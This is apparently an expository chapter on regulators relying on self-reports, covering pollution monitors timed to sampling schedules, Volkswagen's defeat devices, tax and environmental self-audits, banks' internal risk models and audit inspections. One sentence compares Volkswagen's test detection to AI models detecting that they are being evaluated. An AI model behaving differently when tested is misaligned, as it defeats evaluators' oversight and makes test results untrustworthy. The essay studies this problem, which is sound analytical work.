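An accurate measurement can still mislead if the regulated party influences its timing. In the United States, the EPA sets limits for fine particles in the air, and state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether each county meets them. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money. Many monitors sample only once every six days, because this costs about half as much as daily sampling. The EPA publishes the sampling dates a year ahead.

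In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used 13 years of satellite data to measure particles around these sites on days when nobody was sampling. Pollution should not naturally follow a six-day cycle, so a consistent dip on sampling days would suggest that someone was responding to the sampling schedule.

| Monitoring sites | How much higher pollution was on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Sampled every six days | 1.6% |
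| Sampled every six days, after a month above the annual limit | Over 7% |
| Sampled every three days | Under 0.3%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Sampled every day | No gap found |
| Formerly sampled every six days, now closed | No gap found |

The average gap is small, but it grew when a county was at risk of failing. Suppose the air contains 16 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre on unmonitored days and 7 percent less on the sampling day, or about 14.9. The true average over six days is 15.8, which is above the annual limit of 15 that applied during the study. The monitor's average is below it. (The EPA uses a three-year average, so a county would have to keep this up for a long time, and a gap in satellite readings may not match the gap at ground level.)

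Back-checks like those used in Gujarat would not reveal this problem if engineers repeated the measurement on the same day, because the reading was correct. The EPA would need measurements on days local officials could not predict.

Zou suspected that local governments coordinated some of the cuts, since factories rarely know how close their county is to the limit. On sampling days, cities were 10 percent more likely to issue a public air quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it can explain only part of the gap.

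Local agencies can also avoid recording a day of high pollution by switching off the air monitor. The EPA generally lets a monitor miss up to 25% of its required samples each quarter, and it ignores the missing days when it calculates averages. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) begins with a monitor on a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013, officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, which caused huge traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around that time.

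The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, and the monitor had already stopped three days before the lanes closed. But its longer record was suspicious too. It normally collected data on 88 percent of days, and that share fell by about 28 percentage points on days when the city warned of high pollution.

The researchers then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors that were supposed to operate every day, comparing each monitor's gaps around real warnings with its gaps around thousands of randomly chosen dates. About 12 percent of the monitors had an unusual pattern. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent, so many of the flagged monitors may be false positives. The stronger evidence is that flagged monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas, although the test ignored location. Mu and colleagues flagged 23 of 86 monitors in the Phoenix area, but very few of the many monitors in Chicago and Philadelphia.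 Monitors were also more likely to be flagged in counties that were already violating the federal limits.

EPA officials suggested a harmless explanation: local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. The researchers replied that this would be odd preparation, since the monitors then missed the peak. Neither side could show what the agencies intended. The data are biased either way, because the missing days are dirtier than average and their absence makes the air look cleaner.

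### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

American counties had to guess when pollution would matter most, but Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect the emissions test itself. Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that the car meets emissions limits in a laboratory, where it follows a set driving pattern on rollers. Volkswagen's software recognised this test from signals such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position, and ran the pollution controls fully during it. On the road, the software weakened the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

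Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same clean result. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, instead commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while the third car, a BMW, generally met it. The engineers had not been looking for fraud, and the results they published in May 2014 did not prove it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a recall. California's regulator tested the repaired cars, found their emissions still too high, and kept asking for an explanation. Volkswagen admitted to using the software in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its new diesel models.

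Volkswagen committed this violation even though the standard was clear and the potential fine was large. Federal law allowed a civil penalty of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars that the EPA first identified. But Volkswagen had sold these cars for about six years without being caught, so its managers had some reason to think detection was unlikely. This case doesn't show how common such software was, but it does show that a large fine and a precise limit may not be enough when the regulated party can recognise the test. External evaluators of AI models face a related problem when models can detect that they are being tested.

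### What Norwegian importers left off their forms

The air pollution studies inferred cheating from patterns in the data, but Norway's environmental agency compared self-reports with inspections more directly. In 2007 it began enforcing rules on hazardous substances in goods such as toys and electronics, which it had previously checked only after tip-offs. It chose importers at random from a customs list of about 2,000 and either sent an official to complete an audit form at the firm or had the firm complete the same form itself.

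Telle (2012) reports in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* that officials found at least one violation in 54 percent of the firms they visited, while self-audit forms revealed violations in only 30 percent of the firms that completed them. Firms were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should have been about equally likely to break the rules. Self-audits therefore appear to have missed about 44 percent of the violating firms that a visit would have caught ((54 − 30)/54).

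Not all of these omissions were lies. Some firms may not have understood the rules, and an official walking through a warehouse may notice things a form doesn't ask about. The agency also did not record how serious each violation was, so the firms may have left out mostly minor problems. The result still measures how much a regulator can miss by relying on self-reports, even when it chooses the questions and firms have a legal duty to answer.

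The inspections also changed firms' conduct. Among firms that had not been audited the year before, 41 percent were in violation, compared with 26 percent of those that had been. Inspections appeared to reduce later violations more than self-audits did.

Importers randomly chosen to receive a letter announcing more audits were not detectably more likely to comply than the others. The agency sent the letter before the programme began and said in it that it could report serious violations to the police. Telle attributes the result to the agency's habit of starting with a warning. If a firm can wait until an inspector finds a violation and then fix it without a fine, the expected penalty for a first violation is close to zero, however likely detection is. That supports the rival explanation that weak penalties, rather than weak detection, kept compliance low. The letter also did not give the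 probability of an audit. The agency carried out 534 audits during the study, so each firm had roughly a 9 percent chance of being audited each year.

### Danish taxpayers and the income their employers report

Tax authorities can check a self-report more cheaply by getting the same figure from someone else. In Denmark, employers, banks and other institutions report most personal income directly to the government, and taxpayers report the rest, such as earnings from self-employment. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on more than 40,000 people, run with the tax authority, which thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest.

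The auditors found that people had evaded tax on about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported, but on roughly 40 percent of the income they had to report themselves. The 40 percent figure is probably too low, because auditors struggle to trace cash. But it is also a share of net income, after business losses, so the small base makes the percentage look large.

Third-party reporting can keep total evasion low even when self-reports are poor. If third parties report 95 percent of income, evasion rates of 0.3 percent on that income and 40 percent on the rest imply overall evasion of about 2.3 percent (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 40). NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) attributes Denmark's low evasion mainly to the difficulty of cheating when third parties report income. A government that looked only at the total might conclude that its taxpayers were unusually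 honest.

The weakness in the American tax comparison was that people with self-reported income might be more willing to cheat than employees. The second part of the Danish experiment helps with this problem. The following year, the tax authority sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers, telling some that they had a 50 percent chance of an audit and others that an audit was certain. The letters raised the income that people reported themselves but not the income that third parties reported, so a higher chance of detection changed behaviour only where people had room to cheat.

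Telle calls the effects of the letters surprisingly small given such high audit probabilities, while according to the NBER summary they generated substantial revenue. Both can be true, since a small increase per person adds up across a country. But a tax authority could never audit half the population, so more realistic threats would probably achieve less. A second source of information covers everyone without an auditor's visit.

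### When self-reports are reliable

In these studies, the problems with self-reporting were concentrated where an unfavourable figure would hurt the regulated party and that party could avoid producing it without much risk. In the United States, Zou found no gap at more than 800 sites that measured toxic air pollutants on the same six-day calendar. No legal limit applied at those sites, and local governments had nothing to gain from a low reading. Most of the monitors in the study of shutdowns also operated normally.

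A regulator can also change what a company gains from missing data. The EPA's Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide from power plants, requires plants to monitor their chimneys continuously. If a plant records less than 90 percent of its hourly data, the programme fills each gap with the highest reading from the previous 720 hours. Suppose a plant normally emits 100 units an hour and recently peaked at 180. Switching off the monitor for ten hours would add 1,800 units to its recorded emissions instead of about 1,000, and it would need permits for the difference. The companies still supply the data, but the rule makes hiding an hour of high emissions more expensive than reporting it. Mu and colleagues report that observers credit this rule for the programme's near-perfect compliance.

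Evidence from American self-policing is also more favourable. Since 1995, the EPA has reduced or waived some penalties for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and fix them. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that facilities which voluntarily disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators inspected these facilities less, and the improvement suggests that they were right to do so.

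However, companies chose whether to disclose, so the programme may have attracted those whose managers already meant to improve. A mandatory reporting law will also cover companies that would never have volunteered.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined which companies kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace traditional enforcement.

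Their finding about threats does not fit well with a simple theory of deterrence, in which a threat should always help. One possible reason is that a company facing punishment adopts a self-policing programme to satisfy the regulator and loses interest once the pressure ends. The finding on surveillance fits the theory better, since self-reporting in Kaplow and Shavell's model also depends on the risk of inspection.

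### Fewer staff to check the reports

The EPA now has fewer people to do this checking. In July 2025 it announced that its workforce would fall to 12,448, down 23 percent from 16,155 that January. These figures cover the whole agency, so they don't show how many inspectors it lost. The White House also proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress rejected most of that cut. State agencies also carry out many inspections, and they may make up for some of the loss or face similar cuts.

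In September 2025 the agency also proposed ending greenhouse gas reporting for most of the roughly 8,000 facilities and suppliers that file each year, arguing that the programme had no material effect on health or the environment. Even imperfect reports give outsiders a figure to compare with satellite or aircraft measurements. If a facility files nothing, researchers may still detect its emissions, but they can no longer show that it misreported them.

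## What happened when banks calculated their own risk?

Researchers could check pollution readings against satellites, but nobody can directly check a bank's estimate that a borrower has a 0.1 percent chance of default in a given year, because the borrower either defaults or doesn't. Suppose a bank gives this estimate for 1,000 borrowers whose true chance of default is 0.2 percent a year. The bank would expect one default a year and see two on average. But even if its estimate were right and defaults were independent, it would see two or more in about 26 percent of years, so two defaults in one year would be only weak evidence that the estimate was too low.

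Since 2007, many countries have let large banks use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they need, once a supervisor has approved the models. American supervisors issued guidance in 2011 on how banks should check models of every kind, and replaced it in April 2026.

### How a lower estimate reduces required capital

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders, including profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Basel accords, a set of international standards, require capital of at least 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, which are the sum of the bank's assets, each multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk. The first accord, from 1988, fixed these percentages by category. The percentage for an ordinary company loan was 100, so a bank needed €8 million of capital for a €100 million loan, whether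 the company was financially sound or close to failure.

The second accord, Basel II, let banks calculate the weights with their own models. The most important input is the probability of default, which is the chance that the borrower will default within a year. A formula set by regulators turns it into a risk weight, and

required capital = 8% × risk weight × loan

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives figures that show how a bank's estimate of default risk changes the capital it must hold. A default probability of 0.49 percent produces a risk weight of about 73 percent, while 0.38 percent produces 65 percent. On an unsecured loan of €100 million, the lower estimate cuts required capital from about €5.8 million to €5.2 million. The bank can lend the difference or pay it out to shareholders.

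In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years before the supervisor would approve it. The bank then had to validate the model every year and adjust it if defaults didn't match the predictions. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors didn't have enough staff to examine them all at once.

### Reported risk fell after supervisors approved the models

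Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. Between 2007 and 2010, regulators approved all of them to use their own risk models. After approval, the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell from an average of 0.515 to 0.486. For the average bank, this raised the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets from 10.57 to 11.21 percent without any new capital.

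The fall alone doesn't show that banks were cheating, since regulators had intended the models to lower requirements somewhat. Banks might have switched to safer loans, or their models might have corrected old risk weights that were too high. The models might also have contained honest mistakes.

Mariathasan and Merrouche tested each of these explanations against deliberate underreporting. They controlled for the types of loans each bank held to see whether banks had switched to safer ones. Few banks published this information, so the sample shrank to 148 yearly observations, and the average effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect remained for banks with little capital, which had the most to gain from a lower capital requirement.

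If the models had measured risk better, banks could have operated with less capital without becoming more fragile. The researchers therefore examined banks that later went bankrupt or were rescued, nationalised or forced into mergers by governments. Among those still using fixed weights, reported risk rose before they failed, as it should have. It did not rise among banks using their own models, and it fell at those of them with little capital.

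At weakly capitalised banks, the share of loans in trouble did not rise after approval. Honest mistakes should have raised it by leading banks to make more bad loans. This is weaker evidence because, as Mariathasan and Merrouche acknowledged, a struggling bank may also be slow to admit that a loan has gone bad.

Their results on supervision are the most relevant to the detection hypothesis. Reported risk fell less in countries with stronger rules on the external auditing of banks, such as a duty on auditors to report misconduct to the supervisor. It fell more where the supervisor oversaw many banks that used their own models, and presumably had less time for each bank. Countries with many such banks may differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. The researchers could not fully rule out any of the explanations, but they concluded that only deliberate underreporting fitted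 all their results.

### Two banks, one borrower

German loan records allow a cleaner test. Of the 1,603 banks that Behn and colleagues studied, 45 adopted the new approach. These banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as the supervisor approved the models. A company could therefore borrow from two of these banks when only one of them had its required capital affected by its own estimate. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within the same year, so their estimates should have been similar.

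Banks reported default probabilities 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimate affected their capital requirements. In an earlier version of the study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) found that these estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. The error was proportionally largest for borrowers that banks described as safest, where a small reduction in the estimate lowers required capital the most.

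| Default probability the bank reported | Actual defaults relative to the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, using the estimate | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the formula had used actual default rates, these banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of the loans, or 76 percent more. This rough calculation suggests that the underreporting was large enough to weaken the banks' protection against losses.

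Better measurement can't explain these results, because more accurate models would have predicted defaults more closely. The banks predicted an average default rate of 1.8 percent on loans under the new approach, but between 2.1 and 3.0 percent defaulted each year. On loans they had not yet moved to that approach, where the estimates had no effect on their capital, the same banks were about right or slightly too cautious. They predicted 2.6 percent, and between 1.9 and 2.6 percent defaulted. The approved models were somewhat better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, but the default probabilities they produced were too low.

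Surprise at the financial crisis does not easily explain the difference between the two groups of loans, even though the data begin in 2008. A surprise should have affected both groups, and the difference persisted through Germany's recovery until the study ended in 2012.

The banks seem to have known about the extra risk, because they charged an average of 8.8 percent interest on loans under the new approach and 7.9 percent on the others. The difference also appeared between loans to the same company in the same year. A bank that thought a loan was safer would normally charge less for it. However, interest rates had to be inferred from repayments and company accounts, which was possible for only a small part of the sample. A bank may also charge more because the borrower has few alternatives.

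### Why the underreporting was hard to detect

The banks don't seem to have lowered their old estimates. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimates for existing borrowers when their loans moved to the new approach. But by 2009, estimates were too low by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it.

One possible reason is that default models can include subjective judgments, such as the quality of a company's management. A loan officer who doubts a manager can omit those doubts, and the approved model will then produce a lower probability of default. An examiner who reruns the model will get the same result and find no false document. Behn and colleagues stressed that their study was not about outright fraud.

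Two other results link the underreporting to incentives and detection. For the same company in the same year, banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities than banks with more. The bias was smaller for companies with a credit rating from an outside agency, which a supervisor can compare with the bank's estimate. The second result fits the detection hypothesis, but only 0.1 percent of the companies were rated, and rated companies may also be easier to assess.

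The supervisor also had plenty of data. The researchers used a register in which Germany's central bank collects information on every loan of at least €1.5 million, and from 2008 it included the banks' own default estimates. In principle, officials could have searched for borrowers whose risk two banks had estimated very differently, without waiting for anyone to default. Examiners could then have investigated those estimates, although a difference would not have proved that either bank was wrong.

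Weak penalties could also explain the underreporting. Suppose a low estimate lets a bank operate with €1 billion less capital, and each euro of capital costs the bank five cents a year more than a euro of borrowing. The bank saves €50 million a year. If the supervisor discovers the problem after five years and only orders a correction, the bank keeps €250 million, so it would have an incentive to underreport even if it were certain to be caught then. None of these studies varied the penalty, so they can't separate its effect from that of weak detection.

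### What supervisors found when they visited

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, began reviewing their models in 2016. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The review covered models for market risk and loans, and concentrated on the most important loan models.

Supervisors had already approved these models, but the investigators recorded more than 5,800 problems and rated about 30 percent of them as severe. In the investigations of models for households and small businesses, 67 percent found at least one severe problem with the estimated probability of default, and 95 percent found at least one with the estimate of how much the bank would lose after a default.

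The ECB estimated that its corrections, together with model changes it approved during the review, would raise risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 percent of the amount the reviewed models covered. At the basic 8 percent requirement, banks would need €22 billion more capital. The average bank's main capital ratio fell by 71 basis points. This is coincidentally close to the 64 basis points that the average bank in Mariathasan and Merrouche's study gained from using its own models, though the samples and measures differ.

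Not all of the €275 billion was misreporting. The ECB did not separate the amount that came from banks understating their risk from the amount that came from banks following a looser reading of the rules. It attributed some of the problems to national supervisors understanding the requirements differently, and others to a lack of clear guidance. Some models fell short only of draft rules that were not yet in force. In some portfolios, such as loans to large companies, banks had few past defaults to learn from, and the ECB often imposed more cautious figures because the data were poor.

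The figure therefore measures how much the result changed when a better-informed supervisor applied one interpretation everywhere. It doesn't measure how much banks had cheated, which could be more than the figure because investigators could have missed the kind of selective judgment that Behn and colleagues suspected.

Vague rules also limited what the ECB could demand. When the rules prescribed a method, such as how to calculate a default rate, the ECB more often ordered banks to change their practices. When banks could design their own approach, the ECB often asked them to document, analyse or justify their choices better. An investigator with full access to a model may still struggle to prove a violation if the rules allow many methods.

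The ECB could penalize a bank by restricting a model's use, requiring a more cautious calculation or withdrawing permission to use the model. Of the 253 formal decisions that followed the review, 74 percent included at least one restriction. When a problem had led a bank to hold too little capital, the ECB acted immediately, without waiting for the bank to repair the model.

Regulators have since tried to make detection matter less. The final version of the next accord, Basel III, stops banks from using their own models to estimate losses after default for some types of loans. It also requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €55 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Making its models more optimistic would not lower that figure. But a bank whose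 loans really are that safe has to hold more capital than it needs.

### What American supervisors asked banks to check

In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve issued guidance in a letter known as SR 11-7, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted the same text. The guidance applied to models that banks used for any purpose, including calculating capital, approving loans and valuing trades.

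The letter asked banks to keep a list of their models and to have people who had not built a model validate it. Validators checked whether the model's theory and data made sense, whether it still worked as conditions changed, and whether its predictions matched what happened. The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understood the model, were independent enough to be objective, and had enough influence to get the model changed. DeAngelo defines audit quality as the chance that an auditor will both find a problem and report it. This definition leaves out influence, and a validator's report achieves little if the head of trading can ignore it.

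SR 11-7 was guidance, so regulators could not fine a bank simply for departing from it. Examiners reviewed banks' validation work and could issue a "matter requiring attention", a written demand that the bank fix a problem. If poor control of models amounted to an unsafe practice, the agency could issue a formal order or a fine. Matters requiring attention are confidential, so outsiders can't count how often examiners criticised banks over their models or tell whether the models improved as a result.

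### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's losses in 2012 show how such checks can fail even when examiners work inside the bank. Its Chief Investment Office had built up huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies default. The positions were so large that other traders called the London trader behind them the London Whale. The bank lost about $6.2 billion.

In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. Later that month the bank introduced a new model that roughly halved the estimate, which brought the office back within its limit without any reduction in its positions. The model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data into them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was.

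The bank's own model reviewers had approved the new model. JPMorgan's internal investigation later found that the trading office had pressed them to hurry, and that this pressure may have made them more willing to overlook flaws. They had the expertise and access to challenge the model but perhaps lacked the independence.

The OCC missed the warning as well. A US Senate investigation found that the bank had disclosed both the exceeded limit and the new model in routine reports to the agency, but that the agency had not followed up. The bank had also withheld some information about the office's trading. In September 2013, American and British regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million for failures in its controls and reporting.

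This was partly a failure of detection, though examiners had enough information to start asking questions. Unlike in the German case, JPMorgan's shareholders paid for the mistake, so the bank as a whole had a strong reason to want an accurate model. But the people who benefited from a low estimate worked in the office whose risk the model measured.

### The 2026 guidance

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the main parts of validation. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and gives them more freedom to decide how thoroughly to check each model.

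The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for not following it. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the agencies' 2021 rules already barred examiners from criticising a bank only for departing from guidance. The agencies can still act if poor control of models breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe practice, but an examiner who finds that a bank skipped validation must now connect the omission to one of these grounds.

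The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own. The agencies say they excluded both because they are new and changing quickly. Banks are supposed to use their general risk controls for whatever the guidance excludes. The guidance still covers other AI models, such as one that only predicts whether a borrower will repay. A bank could therefore have detailed guidance for checking a conventional credit-scoring model but none for an AI agent that moves customers' money.

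In November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess these newer systems. It calls them "Super Intelligence", the term that a recent executive order substituted for artificial intelligence. The OCC advises examiners to focus on what a system can do and how closely people supervise it. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework creates no new duties for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. Examiners may become better at spotting a badly controlled AI agent without gaining a specific rule to enforce.

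*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group has also published questions for examiners to ask about AI, documents to request and a way to rank risks. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks.

### Fewer grounds for criticism

Other changes in 2026 make it harder for examiners to act on what they find. In August the OCC and the FDIC finalised rules that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit how far back they can look, according to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes this as a shift away from concerns about process and documentation.

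The agencies have a reasonable case for this change, because examiners who spend their time on missing paperwork may overlook a bank that is close to failing. But problems in a bank's processes often reveal a bad model before it causes losses. At JPMorgan in January 2012, an examiner could have found a rushed review and a spreadsheet that staff updated by hand, months before the bank disclosed large losses. Under the new rules, an examiner might have to show that such faults threatened serious financial harm, which is difficult when the bank measures its risk with the faulty model. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop the limits on criticism because of the growing risks from AI.

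Examiners will also visit some banks less often. Up to 188 more community banks may qualify for an examination every 18 months, according to *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (Sanneh, 2026). If all of them previously had annual examinations, the total would fall from 188 a year to about 125. These small banks are less likely to build complex models of their own, so the effect on model supervision is probably minor.

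Staff cuts could matter more. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve announced plans to shrink the supervision division at its Washington headquarters by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. But most of the Fed's examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks, so that figure doesn't show how many fewer people will be available to examine banks' models.

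## Do audits improve when someone inspects the auditors?

Bank examiners inspect a bank's models directly, but for public companies' accounts, American law relies on an accounting firm that the company hires and pays. Since 2002 a public body has inspected these firms, which resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, except that the client still chooses the auditor. Large online platforms in the European Union also pay for their own audits, but the regulator there mainly investigates the platforms, not the auditors.

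### Peer review and the fall of Arthur Andersen

Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another. These peer reviews had some value. Firms with more reported weaknesses were more likely to face malpractice claims, and firms lost clients after bad reviews. But the reviewers came from the same small industry and had little to gain by being harsh. In January 2002, a month after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that Deloitte had given Andersen a clean review.

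According to DeAngelo's theory, Andersen should also have been honest, because a large auditor stands to lose its other clients if someone exposes a false report. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue. Andersen had far more to lose than to gain by approving bad accounts, and it collapsed within a year of Enron's bankruptcy. But the partners who handled Enron had different incentives, because Enron was a huge client for their office and most of the loss from a scandal would fall on colleagues elsewhere.

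### How inspectors check an audit

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the collapses of Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The board inspects accounting firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), inspectors visited 171 firms in 2024 and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits. Inspectors pick some audits that look risky and others at random, and the firm has no say.

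Inspectors read the auditor's working papers and interview the people who did the work. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the inspection report, which lists audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. In most cases inspectors can't tell whether the company's accounts were wrong, because they check the auditor's file and don't audit the company again.

### Countries that kept the inspectors out

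The board must also inspect foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some governments have refused to let its inspectors in. China, for example, blocked full inspections until 2022. Two foreign companies could therefore list in New York under the same American rules, while inspectors could review the audit files of only one.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used this difference as a natural experiment. Auditors that inspectors could reach were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often. Their clients also showed less earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make profits look better. The two sets of auditors showed no observable difference before inspections began, so a permanent difference between the countries probably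 doesn't explain the result.

Lamoreaux found the effect both in countries with a local audit regulator and in countries without one. This makes it less likely that the effect came from countries tightening their own audit rules around the time they admitted inspectors.

Warnings that a company may go out of business are the weakest of the three measures. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* compared public measures with the deficiencies inspectors found in individual audits. Audits with such warnings had more deficiencies than audits without them. An auditor may add a warning to protect itself from blame instead of doing more work.

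The result is still some of the better evidence for the detection hypothesis, because clients chose and paid the auditors in both groups. But access to the files also makes it easier to punish an auditor, so the study can't separate fear of discovery from fear of sanctions.

Inspections also seem to affect audits that the board has no power to inspect. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that had no American listing but used auditors registered with the board. Audits of these companies improved after the auditor's first inspection, by more than they already had under the threat of inspection. An auditor that changes its methods or retrains its staff for audits that can be inspected may use the same methods and staff for its other audits.

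Investors seem to value the inspections too. Shroff (2019), in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, found that after their auditor received an inspection report with no deficiencies, companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4 percent of their assets and increased investment by 0.5 percent of assets. The sample covered 35 countries from 2002 to 2014, according to MIT Sloan.

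The effects were larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. The effect on financing was also stronger where corruption was low and the rule of law was strong, so inspections may help less where investors can't rely on the courts. However, Shroff's results only measure investors' trust in the accounts, and investors can trust accounts that are wrong.

After inspectors gained full access in mainland China and Hong Kong, they found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they reported on, which came from two large firms. The board said high deficiency rates were to be expected in a first inspection. Eight audits are too few to compare with other countries, but the result fits Lamoreaux's finding that auditors do worse work when nobody can inspect their files.

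### What the deficiency rates measure

The board's inspection reports show how often inspectors found a Part I.A deficiency. The rates below combine those figures with figures for the six largest American firms from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
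| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| All six | 34% | 26% | 13% |

Smaller firms do worse. Across all firms inspected in 2023, after more than 20 years of inspections, 46 percent of the reviewed audits were still deficient. US senators Warren and Whitehouse (2024) called that rate "exorbitantly high" in a letter to the board.

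These rates don't apply to audits in general, because inspectors deliberately choose more of the risky ones. Suppose 40 percent of risky audits and 10 percent of ordinary ones are deficient. If 80 percent of the audits that inspectors choose are risky, they will report a rate of 34 percent. If they choose equal numbers of each, the rate will be 25 percent, even though no auditor has changed anything. A separate rate for the randomly chosen audits would be a better guide to the industry.

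The Center for Audit Quality, the industry's own body, stresses in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that deficiencies rarely lead a company to correct its accounts. Of the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed at the six firms in 2025, 39 had a Part I.A deficiency and only one led to a correction. Many deficiencies may therefore have been harmless. But corrections may also be rare because the auditor responsible for the deficiency does the follow-up work, and neither it nor its client gains much from discovering an error.

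The fall in 2025, from 20 to 8 percent for the four largest firms combined, is harder to interpret. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the board's legal office, doubts that better auditing explains all of it. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. He suspects that the board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, removed some findings. A firm can challenge draft findings before the board publishes them, and the law keeps these challenges secret. The final reports for the four firms were dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's reports all had the same date.

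Kramer admits that this is speculation, and some evidence counts against it. Preliminary results had already indicated an improvement in 2025, before the board's new chairman took office in February 2026. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The rates also fell in the 2024 inspections, under the previous board, including at the two firms outside the largest four. Comparing the draft findings with the published ones would settle much of the question, and Kramer points out that the audit committees of the firms' clients can ask for both.

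### Cost, box-ticking and the KPMG leak

Inspections are expensive. The board's budget for 2027 is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In 2024 it reviewed just over 900 audits, including those of brokers and dealers. At that rate the 2027 budget would come to about $390,000 per audit reviewed, although it also covers writing standards and bringing cases. Companies also pay more, because audit fees rise after inspectors report more deficiencies.

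Inspections may also reward paperwork, because inspectors judge the evidence in the file. A firm can improve its inspection results by auditing better or by documenting the same work more fully. Some evidence suggests better auditing. After inspectors criticised firms' audits of financial controls, those firms issued more adverse opinions on controls, including to clients whose accounts contained errors. Better documentation alone would not have produced those opinions.

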